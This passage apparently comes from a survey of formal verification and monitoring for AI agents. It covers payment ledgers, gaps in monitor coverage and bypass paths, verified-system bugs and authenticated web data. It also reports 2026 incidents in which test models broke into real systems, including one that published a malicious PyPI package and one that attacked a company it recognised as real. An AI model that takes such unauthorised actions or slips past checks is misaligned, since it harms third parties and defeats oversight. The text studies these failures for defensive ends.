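For the budget, Ciliberto and colleagues show how to meet all three conditions. The payment provider issues single-use cards, each with its own spending limit, and the Airlock enters each limit in a ledger before it requests the card. For each card *j*, let *a*ⱼ be the amount that merchants have charged, *u*ⱼ the limit that the provider set, and *r*ⱼ the limit in the ledger. The ledger describes the world correctly when

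*a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ for every card *j*.

Adding these up shows that the total charged is at most the ledger total, which the contract caps at 2,000 euros.

The Airlock writes the entry without waiting for the provider's reply, because otherwise a hotel could charge a card that was not yet in the ledger. If a request times out, the Airlock repeats it under the same identifier so that the provider does not issue a second 900-euro card. The Airlock never deletes an entry, because a charge may arrive after the contract has ended.

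People can verify from the Airlock's program that *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ, as long as only the Airlock can use its credentials. But *a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ depends on the provider. If the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by 2%, a card with a 900-euro limit can be charged 918 euros, and the ledger has to reserve that amount. The family can't prove that the provider will enforce its limits, so it has to find other evidence or accept the risk.

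### Actions that bypass the check

This argument also requires complete mediation, meaning that every payment goes through the check. If the agent finds a saved card number and spends another 500 euros directly, the ledger no longer matches what has been spent. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agent can safely keep some direct access if the models account for everything the agent could do with that access. For example, the family could give the agent a prepaid card with 100 euros on it and reduce the budget for checked payments to 1,900 euros.

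Designers can be wrong about how many of an agent's actions their system checks. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system whose kernel checks agents' tool calls. The author first claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system passed through a check. The author later used a program to list the paths on a running machine, found 59, of which 43 passed through a check, and withdrew the claim. The checks fully covered two kinds of access, including tool calls, but six paths through ordinary system calls remained open.

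An agent can often reach the same result in several ways. A rule on the tool that deletes files achieves little if the agent can also run a delete command in a terminal. *Metis* (2026) therefore argues that a gate should report which paths to an effect it covers. A tool can also do more than its name suggests. If an agent calls a tool to run tests, and the test script sends a file to an outside server, a monitor that checks only tool calls will detect only the request to run tests. *Kairos* (2026) addresses this by placing the monitor on the host machine, where it checks all data entering or leaving the agent's isolated environment. But it does not hold back the agent's replies to its own user, because the design treats harmful text as out of scope.

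Data can leave through the agent's connection to its AI model, which is easy to overlook. If the model runs on another company's servers, the agent sends what it has read there before there is any tool call to check. Suppose the bookkeeping company's policy lets only the bank and the auditor see its invoices. The agent opens an invoice, which is allowed, and sends the text to the model's provider. The model returns a payment order, and the agent proves that the order complies. The provider now has the invoice, but the records show no forbidden disclosure.

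Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties have to decide whether the provider is an intended recipient. If it isn't, they can run the model on a machine they control or in a trusted execution environment. The company could also hide sensitive details from the agent, as the travel contract does with the passport, but a bookkeeping agent needs to read invoices for most of its work.

### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

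Other fields have more experience with formally verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the study still found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and other resources | 11 |
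| Specifications, including one faulty test | 2 |
| Tools used for verification | 3 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Many of the 11 connection bugs were coverage failures in which the real network or disk did something the proof had assumed it wouldn't. In a system called Chapar, the proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers used a type of connection that can deliver the same message twice. When that happened, a server reapplied an old update and could overwrite newer data.

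A specification bug in another system, IronFleet, is closer to a failure of adequacy. The program discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A payment system with the same gap could pay an invoice twice, with a valid proof each time. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include handling duplicates, and they added a code comment saying so.

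One of the verification tools ran the verifier on each file of code but misread the verifier's output. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, the tool reported that the software had passed, even if the software was wrong.

The proofs did protect the protocols they covered. The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, though they spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for them. By contrast, a sample of one year's bug reports from four widely used, unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Three prototypes are too few to estimate how often verified systems fail, but the study does suggest where to test. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and the researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

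*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar pattern in a 2026 test, in which an AI agent attacked a file-compression program that other AI agents had written and verified in Lean. In 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assume is correct. It also crashed the part of the program that opens archives, which nobody had verified, with a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes of data.

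For an agent's payments, the equivalent edges are the code that turns an approved order into a message to the bank and the code that reads the bank's reply. Both need testing even if the budget proof is perfect.

### Authenticated facts from outside

Many records depend on what somebody else's website shows, such as a bank balance or a hotel confirmation. The bookkeeping service can read the bank's website over a secure connection, but it can't prove to the company what it read. Both ends of the connection share the same secret keys, so the service could have forged the bank's messages.

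*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and Malvai, 2019) solves this by splitting a key between the user and a verifier until the website has replied, so the user can't forge the reply. The user can then prove a statement about the data, for example that an account holds at least 5,000 euros, without revealing the rest. This requires no changes to the website and no trusted hardware.

*A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes a related system in which a notary takes part in the connection and signs the data without being able to read it. The user can hide parts of the data and show the rest to several people. The bookkeeping service could use this to give the company an authentic bank statement, even if the bank refuses to sign receipts for agents. The company would have to trust the notary not to help the service cheat.

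These methods prove where data came from, but not that it is true. A hotel can send an authentic confirmation for a room it has already given away. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a monitor that checks agents' tool calls against rules, gives the example of a directory that returns a wrong address because an attacker has taken it over. The monitor correctly follows its rule to use the address in the directory. If the bookkeeping agent looked up suppliers' account numbers in such a directory, it could prove that it paid the listed account even though the money went to a thief.

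An authentic bank statement can also be incomplete. It shows the payments from one account up to the moment the bank sent it, so it would not reveal a second account or a payment made an hour later.

### A false premise about the environment

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find secret text on a fictional target. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

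In the case that concerned Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's systems.

Anthropic did not require formal proofs in these tests, but it is easy to see how one could have gone wrong. Suppose the rule had been that the model may attack only machines in the exercise. A proof could run as follows:

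1. The test network has no connection to the internet.
2. Every machine on the test network belongs to the exercise.
3. The model can reach this machine, so the machine belongs to the exercise.

The reasoning is valid, and a perfect checker would accept it. But the first line is false, so the checker would have approved an attack on a real company. Remote attestation might not have helped either, because every hash would have matched if the mistake was in network settings that nobody measured.

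The false premise does not fully explain what the models did. Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Researchers also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

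A check outside the model would not have depended on what the model believed. For example, a gateway that allowed only listed addresses would have blocked the attacks, provided that the list was right and the gateway could not be bypassed. A check that takes its facts from the agent is much weaker. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

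Anthropic's search for incidents also had incomplete coverage. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. In August, it discovered a fourth among transcripts it had missed in the first search. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

### Who answers for each assumption

Defenders of formal methods can reply that every kind of evidence rests on assumptions, and that a proof at least makes it possible to list them. Ciliberto and colleagues propose organising the list as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each condition the argument depends on. Engineers used assurance cases long before AI agents existed. An assurance case is a tree with the main claim at the top, and each claim rests on the more specific ones below it.

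The parties can deal with an assumption in four ways, or combine several of them. They can prove it from simpler assumptions, have a named party take responsibility for it, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or knowingly accept the risk. For the bookkeeping company, part of the case might look like this:

| Assumption | Who answers for it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway records each payment before sending it | The gateway's developer | A formal proof about the program |
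| Only the gateway can use the bank account | The bookkeeping service | An outside test of who has access |
| The bank takes no more than the recorded amount, including fees | The bank | A written commitment and a daily comparison with the statement |
| The payee list has the right account numbers | The company | A phone call to each new supplier |
| The budget and payee list give enough protection | The company | None, as the company accepts the risk |

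The proof in the top row also depends on a checker, which needs its own entry. After one of the Lean bugs in July 2026, Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, advised organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired version. With an assurance case, the company could look up which of its claims depend on those proofs. It could also look up which claims are affected if the bank changes its fees or access rules.

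The parties can also agree in advance what happens if an assumption fails. If the daily comparison shows that the bank took more than the recorded amount, the company could receive a refund from a reserve fund. This compensates the company after a failure but doesn't prevent one, and it works only for failures that somebody can detect. Even if the bank promises to take responsibility, the parties still need evidence, because the bank may honestly agree to respect the limits and still have a bug in its software.

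An assurance case for Anthropic's tests would have needed an entry for "no internet access", with a named person responsible for testing it. One attempt to open an outside website from the test machines would probably have exposed the mistake. But an assurance case helps only with assumptions somebody writes down, and people tend to leave out the ones they consider obvious.
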